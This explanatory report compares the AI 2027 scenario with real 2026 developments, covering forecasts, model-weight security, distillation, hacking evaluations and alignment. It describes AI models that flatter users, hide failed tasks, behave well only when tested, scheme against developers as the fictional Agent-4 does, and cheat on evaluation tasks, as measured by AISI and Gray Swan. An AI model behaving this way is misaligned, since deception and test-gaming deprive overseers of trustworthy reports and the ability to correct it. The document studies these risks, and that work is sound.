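The AI Futures Project measures how fast events are moving relative to its scenario. If a change predicted to take six months takes twelve, its pace is 50%. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging every prediction separately gave 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned compute, so the team preferred to average by category. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on a standard programming test were behind, with the best model reaching 74.5% against a predicted 85% by mid-2025.

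AI's contribution to research was also behind the scenario. The team judged that by the end of 2025 it had only reached about the level they had originally assumed for the scenario's start, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. Part of the gap therefore already existed when AI 2027 came out, and later progress may have been less disappointing than the grade suggests. The team also noted that AI was helping a lot with coding and less with other parts of research.

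By August the team thought reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. Research uplift was still far behind the other measures, again partly because it started lower, but the team considered the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", a very accurate description. AI's research taste may even be ahead of the scenario. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research decisions whose outcomes can be checked.

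### Forecasts for Automated Coder

In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The August update moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier. The team now gives the most weight to coding uplift, rather than to the length of the coding tasks AI can complete.

In the simplest version of the forecast, Kokotajlo starts from a coding uplift of 2 and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Automated Coder arrives when the uplift reaches 20, so the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. Extrapolating from AI companies' revenue or from task length gave Kokotajlo almost the same date.

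If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, a coding uplift of 2 becomes a researcher uplift of about 1.4 in Kwa's model. Greenblatt's formula then gives a progress multiplier of 1.2. Kokotajlo's own estimate of how much AI helps with coding is therefore hard to reconcile with a multiplier of 1.5 by August, unless AI was also helping considerably with other work.

Kokotajlo also checked the forecast against the scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He took the full model's date and moved it one month earlier. Lifland expected Automated Coder later than the model's date, because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of training data could slow progress. Brendan Halstead, who also works on the model, gave a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030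 and 80% by January 2035. All three forecasts assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments.

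## How the scenario treats Agent-1's security and alignment

### Why Agent-1 becomes worth stealing

In the story, OpenBrain's executives realize in early 2026 that automating research has made security more important. A year earlier, the worst they had to fear from spies was the loss of research secrets, but now a spy could steal the model that speeds up the research. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could increase its own research speed by "nearly 50%" if it had Agent-1's weights.

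Suppose OpenBrain works for a year at Agent-1's multiplier of 1.5, while a rival with equal staff and chips has no help from AI. OpenBrain makes 18 months' worth of algorithmic progress at the human-only pace and the rival makes 12, so OpenBrain's lead grows by six months. If the rival steals Agent-1 at the start of the year and needs a month to get it running, it makes 17.5 months' worth of progress, and OpenBrain's lead grows by only two weeks.

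This example assumes that the rival has no useful AI of its own. In the story, however, DeepCent is only about six months behind OpenBrain, and by early 2026 anyone can download a model at least as good as Agent-0. If DeepCent's existing models gave it a multiplier of 1.2, Agent-1 would make its research 25% faster, not 50%. OpenBrain also releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026, so a rival might be able to pay for access. Stolen weights would still be more useful, because the thief could retrain the model, run as many copies as its chips allowed and hide its work from OpenBrain.

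The rival also needs compute to run the model and to do experiments. Dean expects a leading company to spend about 4% of its compute on running AI for research in 2026, so a rival with half as much compute could match that with 8% of its own. Matching the leader's experiments would be harder. In Greenblatt's formula, halving the compute for experiments slows algorithmic progress to about 73% of its former pace. In a year, the rival would then make 8.8 months' worth of progress without AI and 13.2 with Agent-1. The theft would therefore cut the growth in OpenBrain's lead from 9.2 months to 4.8, or by about half.

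By August 2027, DeepCent is using a stolen copy of Agent-2, but the company still moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

### OpenBrain's security levels

AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's defenses using a scale from RAND, an American research organization. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, matches five security levels to five kinds of attacker.

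| Level | Attackers the company can keep out | Attackers' budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies on standard operations | Up to $10 million | About a year |
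| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Years |

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines the scale more specifically. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the attackers at that level from stealing its best model's weights within two months.

In early 2026 OpenBrain is at SL2, typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 employees. About 5% of them work on security, but the company mostly stops them from introducing measures that would slow research. OpenBrain reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. According to Dean, the main difficulty at that level is restricting the fast internet connections out of the datacenters. OpenBrain is still far from being able to protect itself against foreign governments.

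Real companies have similar reasons to hold back on security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* points out that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Some breaches also do the company no harm at first, such as a hidden backdoor that a foreign government saves for wartime. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

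Spies can also benefit from Agent-1 without copying it, by stealing the better algorithms it helps OpenBrain find. These are much harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that such knowledge is spread across code, messages and people's memories, so nobody can lock it in a single file, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. Dean expects about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to important recent secrets in 2026, and as many as 1% of them, or about 20 people, to be leaking secrets to China.

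### Why China waits for Agent-2

In the story, Chinese intelligence believes in mid-2026 that it can steal OpenBrain's weights with help from its spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders can take Agent-1 or wait for a better model and risk losing their chance. They decide to wait, and China steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

Waiting makes sense if the theft is still possible later. In the simplest case, with no AI or compute shortage of its own to consider, DeepCent would gain about four months of progress by running Agent-1 from June 2026 to February 2027. Agent-2's multiplier of 3, compared with Agent-1's 1.5, would then add an extra month and a half of progress every month, making up for the delay in less than three months. The gamble succeeds in the story because OpenBrain's security doesn't improve enough in the meantime.

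The thieves use an insider's access and get the weights out in under two hours. An Agent-1 agent monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic detects the unusual transfer, but too late to prevent the theft.

### Security and copying in the real 2026

In August 2026, the scenario's authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the SL3 rating that the scenario gives OpenBrain by then. Their main reason was that they thought the companies weren't yet secure against their own AI agents, which could threaten a company from the inside but don't fit neatly into RAND's scale. Security might look better, they thought, if they considered only the weights.

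Companies don't publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun some SL4 work. SL5 is further off. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, but in February 2026 the AI 2027 team estimated the real lead at zero to two months. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team started writing, and that adding an equal competitor later would have meant changing much of the story. When several companies are close together, a thief gains less from choosing the leader, but has more targets and needs only one of them to have weak security.

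A close race also shortens the time companies can keep a model to themselves. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had expected a company to use something like Agent-1 privately for at least four months, but thought the real delay had become very small. One exception is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff were using in March 2026 and which the company offered only to a limited group of partners in April. Where the delay is short, stealing a model gives less of an advantage over paying to use it.

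The authors judged that Chinese companies were about six months behind, as the scenario predicted, but they saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies as it does in the story.

A company can narrow such a gap without stealing weights through distillation, in which it sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting imitation may be weaker than the original. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026).

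People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), cited an American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. RAND's security levels don't cover distillation, because a company could protect its weights perfectly and still give competitors useful training data through its model's answers.

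### Hacking and biological weapons

Agent-1's training also makes it a good hacker. By the end of 2026, real models were at least as impressive. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did.

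The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the result seems closer to the story's Agent-2 than to Agent-1. In the scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers in early 2027. Real AI may therefore have advanced faster than the scenario in hacking, even though its help with research has lagged behind.

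Agent-1 could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons because it has expert knowledge and can search the web. In February 2026, the AI 2027 team judged that real models were on track for this prediction, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety categories for biological risks.

OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests. That assurance depends on keeping the model's weights secure, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. AI 2027 illustrates this with a later model, Agent-3-mini. In July 2027, outside testers retrain it and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs in designing a bioweapon, though it resists misuse well while it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

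### How OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to behave

OpenBrain sets out how it wants Agent-1 to behave in a model specification, or Spec. The Spec combines a few broad goals, such as assisting the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific rules, such as not using certain words. Other AIs help train Agent-1 to memorize the Spec and reason about how it applies. OpenBrain hopes this training will make the model helpful, harmless and honest. The authors later called this an easy prediction, because real companies were already training models this way when AI 2027 came out.

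The training may not work as intended, and OpenBrain has no reliable way to check. If Agent-1 admits that its code failed a test, it may have a lasting commitment to honesty, or it may have only learned that graders rerun the code and penalize false reports. In the second case, it might lie about something they can't verify. Agent-1 would behave the same way in both cases whenever the graders know the right answer. Researchers would have to understand what happens inside the network to tell the difference, and their methods aren't good enough to do that.

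Researchers look for visible faults in Agent-1's behavior. It is often sycophantic, meaning it tells them what they want to hear. In a few staged demonstrations it lies more seriously, for example by hiding evidence of a failed task to get a better rating. In ordinary use, however, there are no longer any incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die.

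A real incident tested that last prediction in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler in public posts. The authors acknowledged that this was as extreme as the earlier cases. But their prediction covered only behavior that users hadn't deliberately provoked, and they thought Grok's behavior came partly from users and partly from the model. They left open whether the incident counted against their prediction.

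### From Agent-1 to an adversarial model

AI 2027 doesn't give Agent-1 an alignment rating, but it rates the later models:

- **Agent-2** is mostly aligned but somewhat sycophantic.
- **Agent-3** is misaligned without plotting against the company. It is honest only about things its training can verify.
- **Agent-4** is adversarial. It knows that its aims differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them.

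Agent-1's misalignment seems relatively mild. The AI Futures Project says that all of Agent-4's predecessors are misaligned, in that none has absorbed the Spec correctly. This matters more in later models, as training focuses more on success at long, difficult tasks and rewards whatever scores well, including falsehoods that nobody catches.

The later models are also harder to inspect. Until Agent-3, researchers can learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning, but Agent-3 reasons largely in strings of numbers. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly truthful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better than in its story.

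Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how the team had chosen this progression, which, unlike the speed of AI progress, has no numerical forecast behind it. Lifland admitted there might not be a "very satisfying answer". The team had worked out each model's goals on a whiteboard, and the overall direction mostly reflected what its members already believed. They had also listed possible goals, which AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* describes. These include following written instructions, doing what the developers intended, and pursuing a distorted version of either. Lifland recalled giving the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

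Lifland argued in defense that a detailed story has to include some specific set of goals, and any such set is unlikely. That is a fair defense of the details of Agent-4's goals, but it gives little reason to expect models to become adversarial at all. The description of Agent-1 is better supported because the authors based it on faults that real models already had.

### The alignment of real models in 2026

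Anthropic's equivalent of the Spec is now quite different from Agent-1's. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This is a sensible response to OpenBrain's problem but doesn't solve it, because Anthropic can't be sure that Claude's acceptance of oversight is deep either.

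Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, details of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Behaving well only when it notices a test is one way a model could show the shallow honesty that worries OpenBrain's researchers.

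In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly quick and covered Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

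This is close to the scenario's view of its early models. Lifland told AXRP that in the first stage of the progression, AI isn't capable enough for its alignment to matter much.

Smaller failures are easier to find. In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests, which it defined as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five leading models tested cheated without being told to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that when AISI asked the models afterward, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

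The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, covers 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates measure cheating on tasks, not lying about the results, so they can't be compared directly with Agent-1's faults. But AI 2027 mentions serious dishonesty only in "a few rigged demos", which sounds milder than the behavior of the worst real models.

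### Whether anyone can grade these predictions

A reader on LessWrong complained that the authors could grade their predictions about benchmarks and revenue but not those about alignment. The reader argued that nobody can confirm that a model is aligned, and that people may not learn it is misaligned until something goes badly wrong.

The complaint is right about the most important question, which is whether Agent-1's honesty is shallow or deep. Both kinds of model may pass the same tests, so good results don't show which kind Agent-1 is. Even a cheating rate of 0.8% could mean that a model follows the rules or that it is good at recognizing tests.

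AI 2027 could have made its predictions about Agent-1's visible faults easier to grade. It gives exact scores for hacking and computer use but describes the model only as "often" sycophantic. If it had predicted how often Agent-1 would flatter users or hide a failure in a particular set of tests, researchers could have compared those numbers with results from 2026 models.
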